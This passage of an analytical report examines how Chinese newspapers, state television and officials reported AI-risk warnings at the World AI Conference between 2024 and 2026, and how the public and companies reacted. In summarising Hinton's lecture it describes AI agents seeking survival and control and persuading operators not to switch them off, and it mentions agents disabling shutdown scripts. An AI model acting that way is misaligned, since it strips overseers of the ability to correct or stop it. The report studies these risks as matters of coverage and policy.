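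There seems to be no published study of how Chinese media cover risk at WAIC. The available evidence consists of a few articles about one lecture, some official summaries, and two CCTV reports in English translation. The articles show that Chinese media sometimes print such warnings, but not how often. The evidence includes no Chinese-language story by CCTV, Xinhua or People's Daily about Geoffrey Hinton's lecture, so it doesn't show that those three left his warning out. A test of the claim about broadcasters would start by comparing items on *Xinwen Lianbo*, CCTV's evening bulletin, on the three opening days (4 July 2024, 26 July 2025 and 17 July 2026) with what people said on stage.

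### Hinton's lecture in five outlets

Hinton's lecture of 26 July 2025 is a good test case because it had a clear argument and many reporters covered it. Song and Chen wrote about it for China Electronics News, a trade newspaper linked to the industry ministry. Wei and Wang (2025) covered it for China Youth Daily, the Communist Youth League's national newspaper. TechNode (2025), a technology news site, ran a short article on the lecture in its Chinese edition.

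Two other reports appeared in English for readers abroad. Jin and Qian wrote one for Yicai Global, the English service of the Shanghai business news group. *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (Wang, 2025) covered the opening for China Daily.

The table compares these reports with the lecture's eight points. "Softened" means the outlet reported the point in a weaker or less complete form.

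| | China Electronics News | China Youth Daily | TechNode | Yicai Global | China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Abroad | Abroad |
| Date in July 2025 | 29 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Placement | Page 5, in three parts of a long article | Page 6, in the headline and the last third of the text | Whole article | Whole article | Paragraphs 5 and 6 of 13 |
| 1. Models understand language as people do | Reported | Reported | Softened | Absent | Absent |
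| 2. Digital systems share knowledge faster | Absent | Reported | Softened | Absent | Absent |
| 3. Agents will try to survive and gain control | Softened | Softened | Reported | Reported | Softened |
| 4. They could persuade people not to switch them off | Absent | Absent | Softened | Reported | Absent |
| 5. The tiger cub | Absent | Softened | Reported | Reported | Softened |
| 6. AI is too useful to get rid of | Absent | Reported | Reported | Softened | Absent |
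| 7. All countries want to prevent a takeover | Absent | Absent | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| 8. Countries should share methods for making AI benevolent | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Softened |

All five reports include the idea that AI might take control from people, but only Yicai Global explains why people couldn't simply turn it off. Hinton said a cleverer system would persuade its operators not to. TechNode comes closest among the domestic outlets, reporting his view that switching AI off is unrealistic, but it leaves out the reason, so a reader might assume that the obstacle is economic. Without Hinton's explanation, the lecture sounds like a general call for caution, and a sceptical reader could reasonably ask why nobody would switch the AI off.

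News outlets worded the tiger analogy differently. In Yicai Global's version, the owner of a tiger cub must make sure it doesn't kill him when it grows up. TechNode also used the word "kill", and its headline included the Chinese idiom 养虎为患, which means raising a tiger and bringing disaster on oneself. The image is easy to report because Chinese readers already know it.

China Youth Daily has a much milder version, in which the grown tiger "may easily surpass humans". But it then says that people must either get rid of the tiger or find a permanent way to protect themselves "in order to survive", so an attentive reader would still see the danger. China Daily's version, written for readers abroad, is the weakest, and says the tiger can lead to "a dangerous situation". An editor who wanted to avoid alarming the Chinese public would have had more reason to weaken the domestic version.

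The number of points a report covers is a poor measure of how alarming it is. China Electronics News fully reported only two of the eight points, and one of those was about how language models work. But it also said that AI would take actions its operators neither wanted nor predicted, and that AGI might escape control and bring disaster. The table marks point 3 as softened because the newspaper didn't explain why an agent would seek control, although it described a severe result.

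### Headlines, products and a long wait for Hinton

China Youth Daily's report is mostly about products. The reporters talked to a camera for 35 seconds at Baidu's stand to have a digital double made. They described a pen that helps children with difficult homework, a phone app that scanned a map almost four metres long, and software that lets small factories take orders for 100 items instead of 10,000. The report covers Hinton in five paragraphs, which appear only after two sections on products.

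A reader who only glanced at the page would have got a different impression and could have learned that a Nobel laureate thought AI might seize power. In the headline, leading figures call on countries to raise "good AI that will not seize power from humans". The editors also printed a photograph of Hinton speaking and repeated the tiger passage in a box.

The article also gave domestic readers an argument missing from both English reports. Hinton told his audience that even if some countries wanted to get rid of AI, others would not agree. This argument concerns coordination between governments as well as the technology's usefulness, and it helps explain why he went on to propose international research.

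The English reports also have advantages. China Daily quoted Geoffrey Hinton's view that the techniques for training a benevolent AI may be "moderately independent" of those for making AI smarter. His proposal depends on this independence. But the article doesn't describe the network of safety institutes he had in mind.

Jin and Qian's account of points 7 and 8 comes from an exclusive interview. They also included Hinton's view, from an earlier speech, that developers should devote at least a third of their computing resources to keeping AI aligned with human intentions. Both reporters work for a Chinese news group, so Yicai may well have published similar material in Chinese, though the English article isn't enough to confirm this.

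### Signs of a common source

The two domestic newspapers seem to have worked partly from the same text. Both report, in almost identical Chinese sentences, Andrew Yao's complaint about the concentration of AI technology, followed by an appeal to spread the benefits to every country and group. They also use the same phrase to introduce Hinton as the opening speaker, and very similar words to describe his proposed international community.

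The common source could have been a press handout, a transcript or the Chinese text on the speakers' slides. China Youth Daily credits its photographs to the organisers, who may have supplied written material too. Whoever prepared the source, or the interpreter, could have weakened the tiger comparison before any reporter or editor worked on the story.

Comparing newspapers can show only so much, because their articles may rely on the same summary. If two such articles leave out the same point, the omission may come from a single decision or an accident, rather than from two editors independently judging the point too sensitive. Readouts of leaders' speeches present the same problem.

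China Electronics News also reported Yao's view that safety becomes more important as AGI approaches, but China Youth Daily left it out, so the articles did not simply copy the source.

### Whether speeches without warnings fared better

Newspapers shorten nearly every speech they cover, so a missing warning means little unless they kept more of the other material. Yan Junjie of MiniMax gave a very optimistic speech at the same forum, which makes it a useful comparison. China Youth Daily gave him two paragraphs, fewer than it gave Hinton. It kept his prediction that AI would become cheaper and have many owners, but dropped his examples of unexpected uses. China Electronics News kept those examples but dropped his figures on how much of MiniMax's code AI was writing.

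The warnings from other speakers show no consistent pattern either.

| Speaker | Message about risk | China Electronics News | China Youth Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI might take control from people | Kept | Kept |
| Zheng Nanning | Self-improving AI might exceed human control | Left out of a report on his talk | No mention of Zheng |
| Eric Schmidt | Governments need red lines on weapons and self-copying systems | Kept | Left out, except for a general appeal for human control |
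| Andrew Yao | Safety matters more as AGI approaches | Kept | Left out of a report on his remarks |
| Zhou Bowen | AI needs built-in safety | Kept | No mention of Zhou |
| Stuart Russell | Loss of control might threaten human civilisation | No mention of Russell | Kept |

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave one of the most severe warnings in either newspaper. According to China Youth Daily, he called the race to build AGI pointless because AGI would create unlimited wealth and should be a resource for everyone. He wanted regulation to ensure an extremely low risk of the technology escaping control and threatening civilisation. The reporters wrote that he had "sounded the alarm" for the world. They also reported that Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, believed safety problems had to be solved before more countries could share in the technology.

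The same article treats Schmidt differently, including his praise for Chinese companies that release their models openly but leaving out his red lines. China Electronics News includes both. If the two newspapers were told to avoid talk of dangerous AI, they applied the instruction in opposite ways.

The most significant omission is Zheng Nanning's warning, because he had briefed the Politburo three months earlier. A Chinese reader might have taken the warning more seriously from him than from a foreign visitor. But he devoted only one slide to safety, and China Electronics News used his talk in a section on the history of AI, where his four stages of development fitted well. An editor short of space could have cut the slide without thinking much about its politics.

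### The Shanghai Consensus

The scientists' joint statement on AI that might deceive people and escape control received much less attention than Hinton did. Yicai Global reported in the last paragraph of its article that Hinton had signed the statement with more than 20 experts, but didn't describe their demands. The articles in China Electronics News, China Youth Daily and China Daily didn't mention the statement.

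Some of the Consensus's language may have reached readers indirectly. TechNode reported that Hinton called on countries to work together on "red lines" for AI safety, which the other four reports of his lecture do not include. China Electronics News wrote that "AI red lines" were again attracting interest, just before its passages on Hinton and Schmidt. Both mentions could refer to the Consensus, but "red lines" was already a common phrase at WAIC, and Schmidt used it himself.

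The lack of coverage has ordinary explanations. The statement came from a separate meeting and had no official standing, and reporters assigned to the main forum had a Nobel laureate and hundreds of new products to write about. It is unclear whether other Chinese outlets covered the statement more fully.

### The readouts of Hinton's meetings

The public accounts of Hinton's meetings with Chen Jining, on 24 July, and with Long Teng come from the officials' side. In the readout of the first meeting that Concordia AI quotes, the guests agreed on the need for balance and said that AI's opportunities came with challenges. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), an English account on the city's website, is blander. In it, Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city, and the guests praise Shanghai's progress in innovation, industry and governance and hope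 for deeper exchanges and the "healthy advancement" of AI. The account mentions safety only in Chen's wish to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", and it omits the guests' remark about challenges.

The English report cites the city's official WeChat account as its source. As with China Daily's coverage of the tiger analogy, the version for foreigners contained less about risk than the one Concordia AI quotes. The city uses its English website partly to attract foreign companies and researchers, so it had an obvious reason to choose the compliments.

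The readout of the meeting with Long is more direct. Besides the remark about human control, it reports that Hinton warned of "multiple safety risks" and called AI a promising area for cooperation between countries. It gives no detail about the risks, so the phrase could mean fraud and faulty software as easily as a system that resists being switched off. The Chen readout attributes its remarks to the guests as a group, so readers can't tell whether Hinton himself praised Shanghai or raised the challenges.

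The missing detail does not prove censorship, since readouts of courtesy meetings are often short and usually record what both sides are happy to have said. But the effect on the public is the same as if it had been censored. Hinton had a chance to explain his fears to a member of the Politburo, and Chinese readers of the official account learned only that he favoured balance.

### Li Qiang's unpublished speech

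The public also has only an official summary of Li Qiang's 2025 speech, which is less detailed than what Concordia AI's staff heard in the hall. News organisations emphasised different parts of the speech. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) has a headline about rules and opens with a call for countries to pay more attention to governing AI together. The AFP report by Bailey and Lin leads with the security risks and connects them with the technology race between China and the United States. The caption of CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025), a short video from China's international broadcaster, mentions only the speech and the proposed cooperation organisation.

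Xinhua's emphasis was fair to the speech, since governance was one of Li's main suggestions. AFP had moved the warning up, so readers who took its story as the neutral account would wrongly conclude that Xinhua had played the warning down.

There is no sign that officials withheld the text because of what Li said about risk, and the difference in rank between him and Xi is a better explanation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had also issued a summary of Li's 2024 speech. By contrast, a government website posted the text of Xi's 2026 speech in Chinese and English the day he gave it, and the Overseas Edition of People's Daily (2026) printed it on page 2 the next morning. Xi said more about loss of control than the published accounts of Li's speeches do, so officials trying to keep the subject out of print would have had more reason to withhold Xi's text than Li's.

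Publication lets regulators reuse a speech's wording in technical frameworks. September's AI Safety Governance Framework copied a sentence from Xi's speech, but nobody can copy the parts of Li's speech that remain unpublished.

### What CCTV did with Xi's speech

The best evidence about state television is the 18 July 2026 edition of *Focus Report*, a CCTV current-affairs programme. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), a Fudan University body whose secretary-general appeared in the programme, posted an English version, *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). The translation is rough and places the opening ceremony in two different buildings, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

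The financial news service Zhitong Caijing carried the official summary of the speech, and the trading platform Webull published a machine translation of it. The translation begins with the tide on the Huangpu River, a group photograph and warm applause, in the same order as the official English account, the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). So even readers of a stock-trading app received wording very close to the state's own.

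In that summary, Xi's observation on risk takes up three sentences, which include the safeguards he wanted and his complaint about national security. *Focus Report* reduced them to one about strengthening awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable.

The programme gave one sentence to each of Xi's four observations, so innovation, relations between civilisations and global governance lost their detail as well. It also dropped the complaint about national security, which one might expect a propagandist to keep.

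The CCTV programme repeated all four questions Xi had asked near the start of his speech, including how people should live with thinking machines. Near the end, it included the appeal to keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control". The translation gives this sentence as narration and doesn't attribute it to Xi. The programme never explained what losing control of an AI system would involve.

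The programme reported Xi's promises to other countries in much more detail, giving figures for the training places, the regional AI centres and the weather-warning system. It also went through China's AI plans since 2016 and put the value of the country's core AI industries at more than one trillion yuan. It mentioned a new plan on AI ethics that calls for sorting risks by level. It reported that more than 20 forums took place on the opening afternoon, but not what anyone said at them.

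Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who had signed the Shanghai Consensus the year before, appeared in the interviews five times but did not talk about AI escaping control. He discussed the historical perspective of Xi's speech, the four questions, the languages and cultures that AI represents poorly, the rivalry between China and the United States, and the need for countries to act through the United Nations. Huo Fupeng, the planning official who had called for international research on frontier safety in 2025, spoke about speeding up governance and about China's industrial advantages.

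CCTV may have asked the two men only about those subjects, its editors may have cut other answers, or the men may have tailored their answers to a programme about Xi's speech. Viewers saw two people who take severe AI risks seriously but did not hear them describe any.

A second broadcast covered the end of the conference on 21 July. The English version, CGAIG's *“China’s Proposal” Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026), is about agreements, training for developing countries and the new World AI Cooperation Organization. It mentions governance several times but no specific danger. Nicholas Dirks, who heads the New York Academy of Sciences, calls China's progress "deeply encouraging". Dirks also co-chairs CGAIG's advisory board, and CGAIG links to a WeChat post as the original, so the text may reflect the centre's interests as well as CCTV's.

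### Why warnings disappeared

Lack of space explains some of the omissions. A reporter can't fit Hinton's argument, with its Lego bricks, tiger and three-year-olds, into a few lines, and the point about persuasion takes several steps to explain. *Focus Report* shortened Xi's four observations equally. But editors also choose what to include. China Youth Daily mentioned a homework pen but left out the central step in Hinton's argument, which suggests that it expected readers to care more about products.

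Other newspapers made similar choices. China Securities Journal (2024) began its report on the opening day of the 2024 conference with the exhibition and its 25 humanoid robots, including one robot's height (168 centimetres) and top speed (3.5 kilometres an hour). Huanqiu organised its 2025 report around five official results and put the Global AI Governance Action Plan fifth, after a collection of Chinese case studies and a weather-warning project. Xinhua's long feature on the 2026 exhibition put economic growth first, under a heading that called AI a new engine of the world economy. Xi had also put innovation first, so the reporters may simply have followed his order of topics.

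Protocol probably matters most on television and in Xinhua's political reporting. gmt8press' *The main content of the "Xinwen Lianbo" (News Broadcast) on December 25th* (2025), a list of items from one evening's bulletin, starts with a Politburo meeting that Xi chaired on party discipline. Progress in information technology comes third, followed by consumer goods and irrigated farmland. The list illustrates why a scientist's lecture would be unlikely to get much airtime on a day when the premier had spoken at the same event, though one bulletin from December can't show how CCTV covered a conference in July.

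Xinhua's feature on the 2026 opening reports that Xi began greeting his guests at about 9:50 and that they posed for a photograph. It also names the piece of music that played as they entered the hall.

Protocol is less useful for explaining the newspaper coverage. The China Electronics News and China Youth Daily articles about the 2025 forum do not mention Premier Li Qiang's speech, and Hinton is the first speaker in both.

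A preference for praise would explain several of these reports. Shanghai's English account of the meeting with Chen included the compliments but left out the challenges. China Youth Daily reported Schmidt's admiration for Chinese models but not his red lines. Editors like foreign approval and have limited room for each guest, so they can cut a warning without anyone having objected to it. This doesn't explain the coverage of Russell, whose remarks in China Youth Daily included a good deal about disaster and no praise for China.

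The remaining explanation is that editors deliberately avoided alarming content. The milder tiger comparison, the missing point about persuasion, and the lack of any specific danger in the *Focus Report* interviews are consistent with this. The evidence against it is stronger for newspapers. An editor trying to avoid alarm would be unlikely to have printed a headline about AI seizing power or told readers that AGI might bring disaster. Editors may still have ruled out content that none of these articles contained, such as criticism of the government's own handling of AI.

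CCTV's finished programmes favoured official promises over descriptions of danger, but it remains unclear whether anyone ordered this or whether it came from the usual habits of reporting on a leader's speech. Scripts from before and after editing would help to answer this, as would an instruction from the propaganda authorities about coverage of the conference.

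## Surveys, interviews and online reaction

A large Chinese audience could see the warnings from WAIC, but there is little sign that they changed public opinion or the way companies work. China's safety researchers seem to have changed the most. In one international survey, people in China were about twice as likely as Americans to say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. One critic argues that this apparent acceptance is largely due to censorship.

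### What three billion views measure

WAIC's promoters claim an online audience in the billions. China Daily reported more than 3 billion views worldwide for the 2026 conference. Thome gives WAIC's own figures for earlier years, about 253 million in 2020 and over 2 billion in 2024, and describes them as counts of viewers. The 2024 figure can't be a count of individual people in China, whose population is about 1.4 billion.

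Other sources use different units for the same years. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality put the "network-wide traffic" (全网流量) of the 2024 conference at over 1.9 billion, 90 percent more than the year before. SHINE's *Record 300,000 visitors attend World AI Conference* (2024), a local English-language report, gave the traffic as 2 billion views.

| Year | Figure | Unit | Source |
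|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 253 million | viewers | Thome |
| 2020 | over 250 million | views | Yuan |
| 2024 | over 1.9 billion | network-wide traffic | Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality |
| 2024 | 2 billion | views | SHINE |
| 2024 | over 2 billion | viewers | Thome |
| 2026 | over 3 billion | views worldwide | China Daily |

None of these sources defines what counts as a view. The total could include opened articles, livestreams watched for a few seconds, and video clips that played automatically as someone scrolled past. One enthusiast following the conference on several platforms could add dozens of views. The nearly twelvefold rise since 2020 may also be partly due to more outlets posting about the event. In 2026 more than 3,700 media representatives registered, over twice as many as the year before, according to CGTN Japanese's *上海で世界人工知能大会が閉幕 来場者40万人超*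 (2026).

Even an accurate total would be of little use for measuring reaction to the warnings, because it covers the whole conference. Someone who watched a robot make tea counts towards the 3 billion, as does someone who watched a lecture on AI that resists being switched off. The 2026 exhibition included 261 large models and more than 300 working machines, and the largest group of forums, 44 out of about 160, was about using AI in industry.

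The figures for single sessions are far smaller. Tsinghua University's governance forum had 150,000 online views in 2026, according to its organisers, which is one in 20,000 of the conference total. Xi's speech must have reached many more people than the forum did, since state television and newspapers carried it across the country. To measure exposure to a warning, researchers would need to know how many people watched or read the passage containing it, and whether they remembered it, since "loss of control" took up a few seconds of a long speech.

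### The tiger on Chinese platforms

Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub was the WAIC warning most likely to spread online. The day after his lecture, Pandaily, an English-language outlet that covers Chinese technology, reported that his warnings had quickly gone viral on Chinese social media and in technology circles. It said Chinese reporters had summed them up with 养虎为患, the tiger idiom that TechNode also put in its headline. The claim that the warnings went viral is plausible, but Pandaily gave no view counts and cited no particular posts or hashtags, so there is no way to tell whether they reached thousands of readers or tens of millions.

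Just before midnight on 27 July 2025, a user of a Chinese discussion board posted an account of the lecture that included both the tiger and the prediction that a cleverer AI would persuade its operators not to turn it off. The user had probably copied a news report, because the post describes the conference as opening "today", although it had opened the day before. One post doesn't show how far the idea spread, but it does show that Chinese readers could find the step in the argument that China Electronics News and China Youth Daily omitted.

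Pandaily also reported that Hinton received a standing ovation when he joined a panel discussion. The audience had chosen to attend a session with a Nobel laureate and may have been applauding his career as much as his warnings. Replies to posts about the lecture would better show whether people were frightened, amused or unconvinced. Researchers would have to collect them quickly, because platforms delete some posts and a search made months later would miss some of the reaction, probably the most critical part.

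### The KPMG survey

The survey evidence comes from a 47-country poll by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, reports that 69 percent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Wang, a human rights researcher, is suspicious of the result. She gives no sample size and doesn't explain how KPMG found its respondents, which matters in a country as varied as China. An online panel, for example, would probably reach more young city-dwellers who already use AI than elderly farmers.

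The question asked people to weigh all the benefits of AI against all the risks, so the gap of 34 percentage points doesn't show that Americans worry more about loss of control. A factory manager in Suzhou who expected AI to double her output could say that the benefits outweighed the risks, even if she thought there was a small chance that it would escape human control. An American who gave the opposite answer might have been thinking about his job, fraud or his electricity bill.

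The survey also doesn't show whether WAIC changed anyone's mind. Wang's article appeared on 25 June 2026, about three weeks before Xi spoke in Shanghai, so the results can't reflect any reaction to his speech. To test this properly, researchers would ask people the same questions before and after a conference, and compare those who had heard a warning with those who hadn't. They would ask how likely people thought it was that humans would lose control of an AI system. They would also ask whether people would accept slower progress to prevent it, because almost anyone will support safety when they don't have to give anything up.

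### What companies told visitors

Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues provide the most direct account of what Chinese companies said in private at WAIC 2026. Graylin found that the laboratories building the most advanced models generally treat safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority of their own. The laboratories already considered the existing rules a burden, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

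This approach limits what a laboratory will look for. If the rules require a chatbot to refuse certain political questions, its developer can comply without checking whether the same model, running as an agent, would disable a shutdown script. A research team with its own safety agenda might run that test anyway. If Graylin is right, the best way to change what Chinese laboratories test is to change the rules, and a speech at WAIC matters mainly if it influences the people who write them.

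His contacts also understood artificial general intelligence differently from many of the scientists who spoke on stage. They defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work", and it was one of several long-term goals. People who think of advanced AI as a very good employee may not recognise it in Hinton's comparison with adults outwitting three-year-olds. But even AI that only meets the modest definition could be dangerous, because a system that could do all of a network administrator's work would also have the administrator's passwords.

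Several contacts argued that American restrictions on chips make Chinese AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power has less available for testing and is more likely to cut corners. The argument has some merit, since testing an agent can mean running it through long tasks hundreds of times. However, the laboratories also want more chips for commercial reasons and might use any extra supply to train larger models. Graylin ranked what Chinese contacts wanted from the United States by how often and how strongly they raised it. Removing companies from sanctions lists came first, followed by access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joint investment and restraint in competition. None of the requests concerned safety, although several people separately told him they would support an international testing standard.

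Founders of smaller companies had more immediate worries. At after-hours gatherings, Sixth Tone found some who were spending years of savings and many who couldn't yet explain how their projects would earn money. The reporter described a "palpable fear of moving too slowly" and missing the AI boom. That fear pushes founders to release products early, whatever they thought of the warnings at the opening ceremony. The same article describes more speakers and founders asking how AI could be governed, even if paying their staff came first for the founders.

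Most of the recorded company opinion from WAIC 2025 comes from speeches that executives gave in front of customers and officials, such as Yan Junjie's cheerful one. Private interviews ought to be franker, but Wang argues that Chinese founders have learned to leave the largest questions about AI to the state. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, when asked why he builds humanoids, always answers that it makes money. Executives at another AI company, Manus, could not leave the country while the government investigated its sale to Meta. A founder who privately feared losing control of AI might well not tell a foreign visitor. Still, Graylin's contacts complained about regulation, so they were not completely guarded.

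Company leaders may also not know what the government is planning. They told Graylin that they faced no official pressure to stop releasing open-weight models, but in the same month Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin suggests that the companies had not yet heard, that officials were still arguing about the policy, or that officials were considering something narrower than a general end to open weights.

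### Regulators and safety researchers

Graylin and Paul Triolo both attended the 2026 conference and wrote for the same Asia Society publication, but they formed different impressions of official thinking. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He concluded that the authorities still cared mainly about whether AI output followed state content rules and avoided politically sensitive topics.

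Graylin therefore expects international proposals about loss of control to make little progress. He thinks China would be more receptive to joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, although he also found that weapons misuse was receiving comparatively little attention.

Triolo, by contrast, saw a "major evolution in thinking" since WAIC 2025. He had found that *anquan* usually referred to public safety and social stability in Chinese discussions, and less often to loss of control or weapons, but he thought this was beginning to change. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked in a discussion on the margins of the conference that they "could have been written by me".

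Triolo and Graylin relied on different sources. Triolo's account comes from panels, closed-door meetings and conversations about AI safety. He gives most attention to Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi's safety institute in Beijing, where specialists work on the subject full-time. Graylin drew on laboratory leaders and people near the regulators. Neither says how many people he spoke to, and most are anonymous. People who go to safety meetings are more likely than others in the industry to think safety is important, so Triolo's sample probably makes the change look broader than it is.

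Much of what Graylin and Triolo report is compatible. Graylin acknowledges that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Triolo says that Shanghai AI Laboratory now treats safety mainly as an engineering problem, to be tested throughout a model's development, rather than as content moderation or compliance. Companies that need to sell their models may view safety differently.

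Triolo and Graylin disagree mainly about the state. Official documents support Triolo on the direction of change, since both the May 2026 policy on agents and September's AI Safety Governance Framework cover loss of control. But Graylin may be right about how regulators spend their time. Listing a danger is easier than testing for it, and the framework isn't binding, whereas Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". His account would look out of date if a Chinese regulator held back a model for deceiving its testers rather than for something it wrote about politics.

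There may also be no single official view. On the Sinica Podcast, Triolo and Samm Sacks discussed whether the CAC, the planning commission or some new body was really responsible for AI safety, but the question was left unanswered. Regional officials have their own priorities because, according to Graylin, their superiors assess them on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Strict testing of frontier models might help social stability by preventing a public accident, but it could slow progress on the other three.

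Other governments share Chinese officials' emphasis on development. Graylin notes that the United Nations received more than 1,500 submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their countries' AI capacity.

### Yaqiu Wang on control and consent

Wang argues that China's AI debate is quiet because the state controls it, and that outsiders shouldn't mistake the quiet for consent. She accepts that many Chinese users are pragmatic and will readily adopt a useful, affordable tool. But she thinks they form their opinions while the government removes criticism and people who object have few ways to organise.

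Wang's best example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. In 2019 Lao criticised the use of facial recognition on the Beijing subway, and she later warned that a proposed national system of online identification would give the state much more control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Wang also lists articles that censors removed. Some urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, some asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, and some warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

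Another example comes from a 2023 Halloween parade in Shanghai, WAIC's host city, where witnesses saw police questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera. The next year, the city confined the festivities to certain places and warned people beforehand. This is weaker evidence about AI, because other costumes mocked other government policies and the police may have been reacting to the satire in general.

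Wang's point about organisation applies to campaign groups as well as deleted posts. In the United States, digital rights groups, unions, environmentalists and parents all campaign about AI, and some parents have sued over chatbots that they blame for their children's suicides. In China, the government has closed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers since Xi came to power in 2012. Someone there who loses work to AI can complain online but will struggle to find a union or campaign group to take up the cause. Platforms can also use AI to find coded criticism and stop a post before it spreads, which makes organising even harder.

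She concedes that people in China can discuss jobs and fraud, especially when they frame them as matters of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over his job, and people widely discussed the case as an example of balancing innovation with protecting workers. The state has also restricted chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. Wang replies that the government chooses which concerns to address and on what terms, which is different from letting the public pressure it.

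Warnings about loss of control are a harder test of her argument because they are more alarming than complaints about scams, yet officials have given them a platform. Hinton issued his at a state-backed conference, and Xi used the phrase himself three weeks after her article. On the day WAIC 2026 closed, CCTV's website (2026) reported to domestic readers in *世界人工智能大会达成丰硕成果* that the conference had released several important safety reports on subjects including the "risk of agents losing control" (智能体失控风险) and emergency management. Qianlong, a Beijing news site, reposted the item that evening. Mo and Wu (2026) published nearly the same list in English for readers abroad in *2026 World AI Conference concludes with wide-ranging outcomes*.

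The CCTV item mentioned the reports in half a sentence, after a credit line of 1.18 trillion yuan for innovative companies, and did not name them or explain their findings. But an editor under orders to keep the subject from the Chinese public could easily have cut the mention. Wang herself never claims that censors remove warnings about loss of control, and she names loss of control as one of the dangers that make cooperation between the two countries necessary.

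Most of her examples have a different target from these warnings. Lao criticised the state's own surveillance, and the articles on foreign tools and the "AI island" questioned its policy. Hinton didn't blame any ministry, and his warning can even support a larger role for the state, since somebody has to set and enforce the limits. The censored articles about creative work fit this pattern less neatly, because they made an ordinary complaint about the effects of a technology. Perhaps they contradicted the official campaign to spread AI through the economy. Their censorship suggests that a subject can be acceptable from a speaker at WAIC and still be risky for someone writing without an official invitation.

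Wang's argument therefore explains the lack of organised opposition better than it explains the survey result. The summary above her article describes the quiet as "control, not consent", but she concludes more moderately that the apparent order is a product of the political system as well as of enthusiasm and pragmatism. The same person might like using AI and also know not to criticise facial recognition on the subway.

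A list experiment could help separate the two. Researchers give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "the government is promoting AI too quickly". Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive one. If far fewer agree when an interviewer asks them directly, many people are hiding their opinions. If the two figures match, the optimism is probably sincere, although censorship could still have contributed to it by limiting what people had read.
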